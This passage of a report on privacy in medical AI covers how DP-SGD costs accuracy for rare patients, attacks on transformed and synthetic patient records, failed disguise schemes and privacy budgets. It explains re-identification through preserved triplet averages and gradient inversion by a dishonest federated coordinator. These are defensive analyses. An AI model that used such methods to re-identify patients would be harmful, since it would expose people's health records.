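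Developers can test a model for memorisation before release. In one test, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave an EHR model the start of real patients' histories and measured how closely its continuations matched the rest. Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results. The researchers suggest adding safeguards or retraining the model if such tests find vulnerable patients. These tests, like any audit, cover only known attacks.

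NHS England went further than Epic in restricting access to Foresight. It kept the data and the trained model inside a secure computing environment, where only approved researchers could use them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing infrastructure but had no access to the records, the model or its outputs.

Even so, NHS England paused the project in June 2025, and it was still paused in mid-July. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that a joint committee of two doctors' organisations had not known the project was using GP data collected for COVID-19 research. Differential privacy would not have resolved that dispute, because the doctors were questioning whether the researchers had permission to use the data.

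## Which patients bear the loss of accuracy?

Patients with rare or unusual conditions usually lose the most, because the model has few records of them to learn from and DP-SGD limits what it learns from each one. Losses by age and sex are less consistent. They were similar across groups in a large hospital X-ray dataset but differed much more in a small CT dataset under strict privacy budgets.

### Why DP-SGD learns less from unusual patients

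Once a model handles most patients well, its errors on them are small, and so are their gradients. An unusual patient still produces a large error and a large gradient, so clipping shrinks that gradient the most. The added noise also obscures rare conditions more than common ones. Hundreds of similar gradients from common cases in a batch add up to a signal far above the noise, while a rare condition may contribute only one or two gradients against the same amount of noise.

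In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that clipping and noise together stop a simple two-layer image network from fitting the details of atypical images, and that the network's error on such images is well above its average error. Their experiments on handwritten digits and everyday photographs agreed with the theory.

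### Why a model may need to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. Pneumonia in a healthy adult would be a common subgroup, and pneumonia in someone with one lung a rare one. If the training data contain a single example of a subgroup and the other records don't reveal its label, the model can only label that subgroup correctly by memorising the example.

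That example may be a fluke that never recurs, in which case memorising it is useless, or it may represent a subgroup that will appear again among future patients. One example is not enough to tell which, so a model that ignores every lone example also loses the useful ones.

Feldman proved that

extra error ≥ τ × (number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in the data. In one calculation, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subgroups with a typical long-tailed distribution. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subgroup. A model that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

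Feldman measures how much a model memorises a record by how much more likely the model is to answer correctly on that record when it is in the training data. Membership attacks exploit the same kind of change, so a defence that removes the change also removes what the model learned from a record with no others like it. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, a differentially private model can label such a record correctly at most 27% of the time.

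The theory is simpler than real medical data, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. It adds that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong. Memorisation can also harm the patients who supplied the data. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* found that training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. Limiting memorisation could therefore protect some of these patients from misdiagnosis but make the model worse for future patients with rare diseases.

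### A disease with five patients in 100,000

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patients with one record each, and five of them have the same rare disease. Training takes 10,000 steps, with batches of about 1,000 patients, a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4. Each of the five patients enters about 100 batches, so together they contribute about 500 clipped gradients. If all of these gradients have the maximum length and point in the same direction, their sum has a length of about 500.

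The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4 at each step and 4 × √10,000 = 400 over the whole run. Even in this best case, the signal is only 1.25 times the noise. For a disease with 5,000 patients, the signal could be 1,250 times the noise.

A better algorithm could not fully solve this problem, because the privacy guarantee limits what any model can learn from five people. Suppose a model trained without those five would correctly diagnose a sixth patient 1% of the time. The Gaussian limit for groups, which multiplies μ by the number of people, gives the highest possible success rate for a model trained with them.

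| ε (with δ = 10⁻⁵) | One patient in the data | Five patients | Ten patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 2 | 3% | 57% | over 99% |
| 4 | 8% | 99% | over 99% |
| 8 | 26% | over 99% | over 99% |

At ε = 1, no training method with this guarantee can reliably learn the disease from five patients. At ε = 4 or above, the guarantee does not rule this out, so any failure comes from the training method or from having too few examples.

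This disease affects 0.005% of patients, so missing it would hardly change the model's overall accuracy. But 1,000 equally rare diseases would together affect 5% of patients if no patient had more than one.

### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first showed this unequal loss in neural networks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They trained a model to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. They found the same pattern for tweets in African-American English, which were far fewer than tweets in standard American English.

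They investigated the cause with handwritten digits, cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. The private model had an ε of 6.23.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 (not reduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but DP-SGD needs both for its privacy guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that unclipped gradients from the 8s were large enough to overcome the noise, and that the model could still learn from clipped gradients when no noise obscured them.

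Group size did not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, reptiles were relatively scarce in the training data, but the private model still classified them well. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which the loss also depends on how varied a group is. In one of the theory's examples, two groups have the same number of records but one contains five times as many subgroups, and that group loses twice as much accuracy when memorisation is limited.

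### Age and sex in a large hospital dataset

The most detailed medical test, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), found much less inequality. It used 193,311 chest X-rays, all labelled by radiologists, from 45,016 patients at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. The researchers pretrained a network of 4.9 million parameters on MIMIC-CXR without differential privacy, then fine-tuned it at six privacy budgets to detect eight findings, with δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ and a guarantee for each X-ray. The table gives the average AUROC without privacy and at the loosest and strictest budgets.

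| Patients | Training X-rays | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Male | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Female | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
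| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

Accuracy fell least for patients under 30, although they were by far the smallest age group. The researchers think this is because younger patients cooperate better during the X-ray and have fewer other illnesses, which makes their images easier to read. They conclude that private training largely did not add to discrimination by age or sex.

That conclusion depends partly on how fairness is measured. The study's main fairness measure compares the share of correct predictions between groups. By this measure, the disadvantage of patients aged 80 and over shrank from 2.7 percentage points without differential privacy to 1.6 at ε = 0.29. But the table shows that the AUROC gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 3.5 points to 5.2. The two measures can move in opposite directions because only the first depends on the decision threshold.

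The researchers also report that the loss of accuracy for each finding was unrelated to how many examples it had, and was larger for findings that were already hard to detect. Both results are weak evidence because the study covered only eight findings. With so few, the correlation of 0.44 with difficulty could easily arise by chance. The least common finding appeared in 6.5% of test images, so the study provides little evidence about a disease with five patients.

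The same paper also reports results on a smaller dataset of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, one per patient, about half of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. The model was not pretrained. AUROC stayed above 0.99 at ε = 8 but fell to 0.956 at ε = 1.06 and 0.868 at ε = 0.29. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the youngest quarter of patients was about 9 points higher than for the other patients, while accuracy for the second-oldest quarter was almost 10 points lower. Without privacy, the difference was within 2 points for every age group. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the researchers noticed harm to some age groups at every budget of ε = 1.06 or below.

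### Why the findings differ

Pretraining explains much of the difference between studies. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2026) compared five starting points and also measured AUROC by sex and in three age bands. The table gives averages over the five X-ray datasets. The age gap is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst age bands, in percentage points, and the worst group is the sex or age band with the lowest AUROC.

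| Starting point | Age gap, no privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 | AUROC of worst group, ε ≤ 1 | Points lost by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 4.8 | 3.6 | 0.498 | 11.4 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.613 | 17.7 |
| Unlabelled web images | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.663 | 15.6 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 6.1 | 7.2 | 0.697 | 9.3 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained without privacy | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.782 | 5.9 |

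At ε ≤ 1, the model with random weights had the smallest performance gap between age groups because it was close to guessing for everyone, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would choose the worst model. Performance was usually worst for patients aged 70 and over. Differences between the sexes were small, at 0.5 to 1.9 points.

Suriyakumar and colleagues had the same problem with intensive care records and X-rays. Private training barely changed the standard fairness measures, and they attribute this to the models' very poor accuracy. They therefore estimated how much each group of training patients helped or harmed a simple model's predictions of death in intensive care. The group that most helped predictions about Black patients was other Black patients when the model was trained without privacy, but white patients when it was trained with DP-SGD. The most helpful group overall also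 changed, from patients who had died to patients who had survived.

Both changes also appeared at an ε of about 350,000, which required very little noise, so clipping is a more likely cause than noise. The estimates varied far more between individual test patients than their averages differed between groups. They suggest one way private training could harm a minority, but they do not measure how many more diagnoses a privately trained model would miss.

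Few other medical studies have examined how the loss of accuracy differs between patient groups. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five among the 74 they reviewed, and Tayebi Arasteh led three of those. One of the three, on speech disorders, found that differential privacy harmed some age groups disproportionately. Most of the evidence concerns age and sex, and the review found almost nothing on combinations of traits, such as older women.

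### The patients most exposed to attack

Small groups were over-represented among the most exposed records in Knolle and colleagues' audit. They may also lose the most accuracy from the noise that protects them. Feldman's argument links the two effects, since an unusual record is exposed because the model has fitted it individually, and that fit may also make the model more accurate for similar patients later.

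Differential privacy protects a woman with a rare cancer whose records are in the training data, but the lost accuracy affects women with the same cancer who come to the hospital later. The smallest groups also don't always lose the most accuracy. In the 2024 X-ray study, the smallest age group lost the least, and small groups aren't necessarily hard to diagnose.

One response is to give small groups a weaker privacy guarantee. Feldman suggests that different privacy budgets could balance the losses between groups, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this for healthcare. They argue that Black mothers in the United States, who already receive worse care, should not have to choose between a prediction that might leak a past abortion and a private one that leads to worse treatment. Their objection is particularly strong for the groups most exposed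 to attacks, because a looser budget would weaken their protection further.

### What could reduce the unequal loss?

Collecting more records from small groups addresses the cause most directly. If ten similar hospitals pooled their data, the model could learn the rare disease from 50 patients instead of five, and the guarantee would no longer prevent that learning even at ε = 1. In the digit experiment, the private model could not learn the 8s at all from 50 images with ε below 10, but reached 77% accuracy with 500. Repeating the same patients' records is not a substitute because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, DP-SGD's usual limits do not hold for records that are repeated or given extra weight.

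Domain-matched pretraining has the best medical evidence. At ε ≤ 1, pretraining on chest X-rays instead of everyday photographs raised the worst group's AUROC from 0.613 to 0.782. The 2024 study also found that pretraining mainly helped under-represented groups when fine-tuning was private. But making the X-ray pretraining private lowered the worst group's AUROC by 8.5 points, compared with 4.9 points for patients overall.

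Adaptive clipping would preserve more of unusual patients' gradients. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose setting each patient's clipping limit according to that patient's own privacy loss, rather than assuming the worst case for everyone. But if a hospital raised the limit from 1 to 5 for one group, it would need to add five times as much noise for everyone to maintain the same guarantee. Without the extra noise, that group's μ would be at least five times as large, which would raise an ε of 1 to more than 6.

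Researchers have worked on such corrections since at least *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), but Mohammadi and colleagues found that almost no medical studies used methods designed for fairness. Under the definition in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), a model is fair if private training lowers accuracy by the same amount for every group. A model could meet that standard and still be much less accurate for one group if it was already less accurate for that group before private training.

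A model could also abstain on rare cases and refer them to a doctor. In principle this fits with differential privacy, because detecting that a patient matches no common pattern requires only the common patterns, which DP-SGD learns best. In practice, a model may misclassify a rare disease as a common one with high confidence, and apparently no one has tested abstention in a privately trained clinical model. A hospital would need to check how many rare cases the model refers and whether doctors have time to see them. If most referrals came from one small group, those patients would wait longer for an answer.

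## Could private training replace or complement the sharing of transformed patient records?

Private training can replace transformed records when a partner only needs a trained model, but not when people need to look at the data, as they often do in medical research. The two can work together if the transformed records stay inside the hospital and only the privately trained model leaves it.

### Why hospitals want records that people can read

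Transformed records are real patient records whose values a hospital has altered so that others can use them. An engineer who opens such a table can spot that one ward recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit, or that blood pressures are an hour out of step with heart rates. A doctor might notice that most patients in a group selected for septic shock have normal blood pressure, so the selection must be wrong. If the hospital shares only a privately trained model, neither of them can inspect the records, and errors they would have caught end up in the model.

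*Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes most privacy technology as "usable but invisible". This group includes DP-SGD and encrypted computation, which trains models on data that nobody can read. Encrypted computation is slow and protects the data only during training, so the finished model can leak as much about its patients as one trained without encryption.

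Transformed records also let partners train any model with ordinary software, repeat the training as often as necessary and change the research question halfway through. With DP-SGD, every training run adds to the patients' privacy loss, and someone with access to the raw records has to carry it out.

### How the scheme alters a record

Wang and colleagues designed their scheme for numerical records, such as hourly heart rates and laboratory values. An AI research agent called SciencePal proposed the transformations, and the human researchers analysed and attacked them.

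The hospital first converts each value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the variable's average. It then moves each value by at most α standard deviations, while keeping the column's average and variance unchanged. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute and α is 1, a reading of 100 can become anything from 85 to 115. The researchers tested three basic transformations and one addition.

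- T1, triplet rotation, divides a series into groups of three consecutive hours. It keeps each group's average and rotates the three deviations from that average by a random angle.
- T2, noise with projection, adds random noise to every value and cuts the noise off at half of α. It then shifts and rescales the column to restore its average and variance.
- T3, reflection, treats the whole column as one point in a space with many dimensions and reflects it in a single mirror.
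- Q-mix shuffles the hours of a patient's stay in a secret order, applies T1 or T2, and then puts the hours back in their original order. The researchers recommend it for a few sensitive variables when data leave the hospital.

The scheme requires little computing power. A 32-core server without a graphics processor typically transformed 30,000 to 50,000 intensive care stays in 20 to 40 minutes, and Q-mix added 20% to 40% to that time.

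### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on the first 48 hours of adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. In their main attack, the attacker has both the real and the transformed series for 20% of the stays and uses these pairs to train a linear model that reconstructs the real series for the rest. R² measures the share of the variation in the real values that the reconstruction recovers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives R² for heart rate.

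| Transformation | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| T2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| T3 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Q-mix with T1 | about 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Q-mix with T2 | about 0 | not reported | not reported |

The researchers rejected T3 for any data that leave the hospital, and keep it as a warning that an elegant transformation can fail to protect anyone. It preserved the statistics of the data almost perfectly, but an attacker with pairs for only 0.01% of the stays could reach an R² of about 0.9.

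T1 and T2 alone also left most of the variation recoverable at α = 1. For T2, the attacker's average error was 0.13 standard deviations, or about two beats per minute if the standard deviation is 15. Q-mix appeared to prevent this recovery, with R² falling to about 0 for both heart rate and glucose. The membership attack had an AUC near 0.5 with or without Q-mix. An attacker matching a Q-mixed series to one of ten candidate patients succeeded at close to the 10% rate expected from guessing.

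The transformed data remained useful. With α = 0.5, a model that classified patients' stays as short, medium or long had an AUROC of about 0.69, against 0.70 on the real data. At α = 1, models for death and readmission typically lost 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC. These losses are much smaller than those Suriyakumar and colleagues found when they applied DP-SGD to intensive care records.

### T1 leaves a fingerprint

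The privacy results look less reassuring when compared with the published definitions. Wang and colleagues do not make the calculations below, but readers can check them using the paper's formulas.

Suppose a patient's heart rates in three consecutive hours are 80, 86 and 92. Their average is 86, and the deviations from it are −6, 0 and 6. A rotation by 30 degrees can turn the three readings into 82.5, 82.5 and 92.9. All three have changed, but their average is still 86 and the sum of the squared deviations is still 72.

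A 48-hour series contains 16 such triplets, so T1 publishes 16 exact averages and 16 exact measures of spread for each patient. Someone who has the patient's true hourly heart rates can calculate the same numbers and search the released table for them. Two patients may share one or two of the averages but will hardly ever share all 16 in the same order. Rounding the released values to whole numbers would change each average by at most half a beat per minute, which would rarely be enough to hide the match.

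The attacker could be a relative with a printout from the bedside monitor or an employee of a hospital that received the patient's chart. An attacker who finds the patient's row learns more than membership, because the row also contains approximate laboratory results and possibly the outcome of the stay.

The fixed averages probably also explain why raising α beyond 2 did not make T1 any safer in the reconstruction tests. A rotation of any size leaves the average of three hourly heart rates unchanged, and that average is already a good estimate of each one because heart rate usually changes little from one hour to the next.

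An attack that looks for these matches should have an AUC close to 1 against T1, so the reported AUC of about 0.5 shows that the membership test was weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited stand-ins for membership attacks and that rigorous tests are still missing.

### Q-mix cannot explain the fall in R²

T2 adds independent noise to each hour, always from the same distribution. If a hospital shuffles the hours, adds the noise and puts the hours back in order, the only difference is which random draw lands on which hour. In symbols, let z be the true series, e the noise and Q the shuffle. Before rescaling, the result is

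Qᵀ(Qz + e) = z + Qᵀe

The shuffled noise Qᵀe has the same distribution as e, and centring, clipping and rescaling don't depend on the order of the hours. Q-mix with T2 therefore produces the same distribution of released data as T2 alone, and an attacker should reconstruct heart rate with an R² of about 0.97 in both cases. Q-mix as the paper defines it cannot cause the reported fall in R² to zero.

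Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. At α = 1, T2's noise is at most half a standard deviation, so an attacker who treats each released value as the true one should reach an R² of roughly 0.8 or more. Shuffling also changes the order of a patient's heart rates but not their maximum, yet the reported R² for inferring that maximum fell from above 0.9 to about 0.1.

The Q-mixed series still contained information about patients. A simple model that predicted long stays from heart rate had an AUROC of 0.647 on data with Q-mix and T1, compared with 0.623 on the real data. The attack results may have arisen because the evaluation compared released series with the wrong patients' originals, or because the code the researchers tested differs from the definition they published. Until the cause is known, a hospital should not rely on the near-zero R².

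Q-mix changes T1, because each triplet combines three hours from different parts of the stay, and the attacker does not know which ones. But the average of all 48 hours and their total spread stay the same. In a release of 50,000 stays, several patients may have the same average heart rate, but few will match on both exactly. Unless the hospital rounds the released values or adds further noise, an attacker with the true series could often still find the patient.

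### Why a limit on each change is not differential privacy

The limit α restricts how far a released value can be from the true value. Differential privacy requires almost the opposite, because the released data must look much the same even if the patient's values had been completely different.

Suppose a patient's true heart rate is 80 and the standard deviation is 15. With α = 1, the released value lies between 65 and 95. If the true rate were 120, the released value would lie between 105 and 135. A released value of 75 is possible only in the first case, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the allowance δ would have to be 1, which permits any leak.

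A hospital could add enough noise to give each released record a differential privacy guarantee, but the record would then be unreadable. If heart rates can range from 30 to 220 beats per minute, replacing one patient's 48 hourly values can move the series by a Euclidean distance of up to 190 × √48, or about 1,316. For μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues call borderline, the noise in each hourly value would need a standard deviation of about 1,316 beats per minute. DP-SGD needs far less noise per patient because it releases only a combined result from many patients, and the same noise protects all of them.

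Keeping the column averages exact is also a problem because someone who knows every other patient's readings can work out the last patient's average, as in the cholesterol example. Here, no noise is added to make the result less exact.

Repeated releases weaken the protection further. The scheme is meant to run every night, and if a patient's record appears in 30 nightly versions with fresh T2 noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.5.

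Wang and colleagues state that their scheme is not differentially private and that no formula converts α into ε. They warn that attackers may be able to exploit repeated exports by comparing versions. They describe the scheme as a filter to apply beforehand rather than a complete defence, and advise hospitals to combine it with contracts and access controls.

### Two earlier schemes that failed

Surviving its designers' own attacks is weak evidence that a scheme for disguising training data is secure. *InstaHide* (2020), for example, mixed each private image with several others and randomly flipped the signs of the pixel values. Its designers tried several attacks without success and published a set of disguised images as a challenge. Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images behind the challenge in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance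 Encoding?* (2020).

In *NeuraCrypt*, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme for hospitals. A hospital would pass its X-rays through a neural network with secret random weights, then publish the scrambled output with the diagnoses. Models trained on this output were competitive with models trained on the original X-rays, and several hospitals could combine their data even though each used a different secret network. The researchers proved that an ideal version of the scheme would be private, but noted that the proof did not cover the network they used.

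NeuraCrypt's developers also published a challenge in which the attacker had to match scrambled X-rays to their originals. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine.

The 2020 paper also proved that if any disguised dataset is still useful for training, an attacker can sometimes do measurably better than chance at telling which of two slightly different datasets it came from. This rules out protection as strong as encryption, which leaves the attacker only a negligible advantage, but doesn't rule out differential privacy, which allows a small advantage and bounds its size.

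InstaHide and NeuraCrypt at least made images unrecognisable to people. A transformed record is harder to protect, because a doctor has to be able to recognise the patient's condition in it. The details that make it medically believable can also help an attacker match it to a person.

### Private synthetic records

A hospital can also train a generator with differential privacy and share the synthetic patient records it produces. Partners can read these records and train any model on them. Because generating records is post-processing, the hospital can publish as many as it likes without adding to anyone's privacy loss.

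Li, Cairns and colleagues (2023) built such a generator for intensive care in *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications*. It produces hourly vital signs and laboratory values, along with the patient's treatments. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether a patient will need drugs to raise blood pressure, then tested the classifier on real patients from MIMIC-III.

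| Training data for the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real records | 0.841 |
| Synthetic records, no privacy | 0.725 |
| Synthetic records, ε = 4 | 0.714 |

Most of the loss came from replacing real records with synthetic ones, and differential privacy added only about 0.01 to it. The comparison also favored the synthetic data, because the generator had trained on 70% of the patients, while the classifier in the first row used real records from only 15%. A more elaborate generator that took each stay's outcome into account raised the non-private result to 0.810, so better generators could recover much of the loss.

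The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than ε = 4 suggests, because the researchers allowed a δ as high as 0.001. That is about 20 times the usual ceiling, which is one divided by the number of patients in the training data. A stricter δ would require more noise and probably reduce the AUROC further.

Li and colleagues also attacked a version of their generator that had trained without noise and so had no formal guarantee. The attacker guessed membership correctly 53% of the time when the generator had trained on 90% of the available training data, and 62% of the time when it had trained on 20%. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) argues that such generators can preserve privacy, but warns that attackers can detect which patients an overfitted one trained on. *MIA-EPT* (2025) found measurable leakage from synthetic tables made by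 diffusion models, using an attack that needs only the published tables.

Hospitals can test synthetic records for membership disclosure before releasing them. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) proposes a risk score based on the distance between a real record and its nearest synthetic neighbour. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) applies a similar idea to differentially private records about behavioural health. It assumes an attacker who has a random half of the real data and can rerun the generator many times to learn how close the nearest synthetic record usually is to the target. Such tests are most useful for finding mistakes in a generator that already has a privacy guarantee.

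Synthetic records are also less useful to read than real ones. If a faulty monitor affected 12 patients, a private generator should not reproduce the fault clearly, because the guarantee limits what it can learn from so few people. Li and colleagues' generator cannot reproduce missing values or irregular gaps between measurements, because the researchers filled and smoothed them before training. Wang and colleagues also filled most gaps before transforming their records. A hospital that wants its engineers to find such defects has to show them the uncleaned data.

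### What each option offers

The options differ most in what a partner receives and how much protection it has. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they show only roughly how much accuracy each option loses.

| | Privately trained model | Private synthetic records | Transformed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Limits every attack on the model | Limits every attack on the records | None |
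| What people can read | Only the model's outputs | Fictional patients | Real patients with altered values |
| What a partner can do | Use the model or adapt it to related tasks | Train any model, if the generator captured the relevant patterns | Train any model |
| Effect of further use | No added privacy loss | No added privacy loss | Each new version can reveal more |
| Loss in AUROC | From about 0.02 to nearly all diagnostic ability | About 0.13 in the intensive care example | About 0.01 to 0.03 |
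| Computation | Slower than ordinary training | Must train a generator, then the partner's model | Under an hour on an ordinary server |

Transformed records do better on accuracy and cost because they stay close to the originals, which is also why they protect patients poorly. For a partner who wants a heart failure risk score, a privately trained model is the better choice if it is accurate enough. A partner with a new research question needs data, and private synthetic records are the only option in the table that provides data with a privacy guarantee. These records may still be too inaccurate, as the synthetic discharge summaries were for coding. In that case, working inside the hospital's secure computing environment would be safer than receiving transformed records.

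A foundation model that a partner trains on transformed records cannot reveal more about the patients than those records do, but nothing limits what the records reveal. If T2 changes a heart rate by only a few beats, a large model could memorise the altered series and expose the patient almost as easily as a model trained on the original.

### A pipeline that uses both

Transformed records are still useful inside a hospital. Analysts often need to know what the data look like but not any patient's exact values, and altering those values reduces what they learn about a patient from a casual look. A hospital could combine transformed records with private training.

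1. Set aside a random group of patients, perhaps 5%, whose records will not go into the model.
2. Make transformed views of those patients' records. Approved staff use them inside the hospital to find errors, check the selection of patients and write the training code. The hospital protects these views as carefully as it protects real records.
3. Choose the learning rate and other settings on public data or on the patients from the first step.
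4. Run the finished code on the raw records of the remaining patients, using DP-SGD with a guarantee for each patient.
5. Audit the model with a strong membership attack and a test for extraction, and keep the detailed results inside the hospital.
6. Release only the model, along with its ε, δ and μ, the unit of privacy and the method of forming batches.

Separating the patients in the first step protects the guarantee from informal leaks. Suppose an analyst notices one patient with an extreme potassium level and adds a rule to the code that excludes such values. The published code or model could then reveal that this patient existed, and the model's ε would not cover the leak. If the patient was never in the training group, the guarantee still holds for everyone in that group. The patients set aside have no formal protection against such leaks, but their records are never used to train the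 model.

The same group can serve as non-members in the audit, since they come from the same hospital as the members. The audit mainly checks for programming errors, such as software that fails to add the noise. If an attack's success clearly exceeds the calculated limit, the hospital should withhold the model and look for the error.

The transformed value of a patient's heart rate depends on the average and standard deviation for the whole hospital, so adding one patient slightly changes everybody's values. DP-SGD limits each patient's own gradient but does not account for these changes in other patients' data. Training on raw records in the fourth step also avoids this problem, unless the hospital standardises the raw data using its own average and standard deviation. The hospital can instead use fixed ranges from medical references, or calculate those statistics with differential privacy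 and include that calculation in the privacy budget.

No published study appears to have tested this whole pipeline. The pipeline would not reduce the accuracy lost to DP-SGD's noise, though cleaner data and better-chosen patients might improve the model in other ways.

### Why the hospital should not publish both

In one of Wang and colleagues' example workflows, a data scientist sends partners both a strongly transformed view of the records and the weights of a trained model. If the hospital had trained that model with differential privacy, every patient in both the view and the training data would lose that protection when the view was shared.

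The privacy losses from releasing the model and the transformed records add up, and the loss from the records has no useful limit. As in the earlier example, a model with ε = 1 can raise an attacker's estimate of the chance that a woman was in the training data from 10% to at most 23%. If the attacker also has her true heart rates and finds their triplet averages in a table of the training patients, the estimate rises to nearly 100%. The model still satisfies its guarantee, since it added little to what the attacker could learn. But the hospital has accepted a less accurate model without keeping her membership private.

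Private training cannot offset the privacy lost by sharing transformed records, whichever comes first. A hospital that shared transformed patient records five years ago cannot restore those patients' privacy by training privately today, although it can protect patients who have arrived since. Private synthetic records, by contrast, have a known privacy loss, so a hospital can publish them together with a privately trained model if it counts both losses in each patient's total.

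### Where federated learning fits

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends the model changes to a coordinator, who combines them. Because the records never leave the hospital, this is an alternative to pooling transformed records from several places, but Yala and colleagues note that it requires the hospitals and developers to coordinate and run the same software.

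Federated learning still needs differential privacy, because the updates and the finished model can leak patient information, but it can reduce the noise needed. If ten hospitals with 200,000 patients each train one model together, the usual formula gives about a tenth of the noise that each would need to train its own model with the same privacy budget, clipping limit and number of steps.

That benefit depends on who adds the noise. If the hospitals don't trust the coordinator, each can add enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. The combined update then contains √10 (about 3.2) times as much noise as necessary. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, avoids most of this excess. Each hospital adds a small share of the noise, and the shares together protect every patient, provided every hospital adds its share and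 keeps it secret.

Federated learning also makes data errors harder to find, because no engineer can compare the hospitals' records. If one hospital records glucose in different units from the other nine, the combined model may get worse without any obvious cause. Each hospital can use transformed views to run the same checks on its own data before training and report only whether its data passed.

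## How strong must the guarantee be, and what does the law ask for?

The right ε depends on which attack a hospital wants to stop and who will have the model. Even a very large ε can prevent the reconstruction of medical images, but hiding a patient's membership in a cancer cohort requires a small ε for each patient. None of the main American or European rules on health data and AI sets a value for ε, so developers have to choose one and justify their choice.

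### The case for large budgets

The best medical evidence for large privacy budgets comes from Ziller, Mueller and colleagues' *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024). They trained models from random weights on more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images (RadImageNet), 10,015 skin lesion photographs (HAM10000) and 131 liver CT scans (MSD Liver).

They then simulated a dishonest coordinator in federated learning, who adds two simple layers to the front of the network and sets the batch size to one. Without noise, the coordinator can recover each image exactly by dividing one part of its gradient by another.

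The table compares accuracy with the risk of reconstruction. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions. The worst-case limit applies to an attacker who already has the target image and only needs to match it to the gradients. In the last row, an image counts as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original is above 80%.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No privacy |
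|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, MCC | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| HAM10000, MCC | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| MSD Liver, Dice for the liver | 0.428 | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.912 | 0.916 |
| MSD Liver, Dice for tumours | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.297 | 0.284 |
| RadImageNet, worst-case limit | 0.00% | 0.04% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000, worst-case limit | 0.03% | 1.2% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
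| MSD Liver, worst-case limit | 1.7% | 18% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Images reconstructed in the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At ε = 10⁹, the models for the two smaller datasets performed about as well as models trained without privacy, yet the attack recovered nothing. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn against using arbitrarily large budgets, because future attacks could come closer to the worst-case limit.

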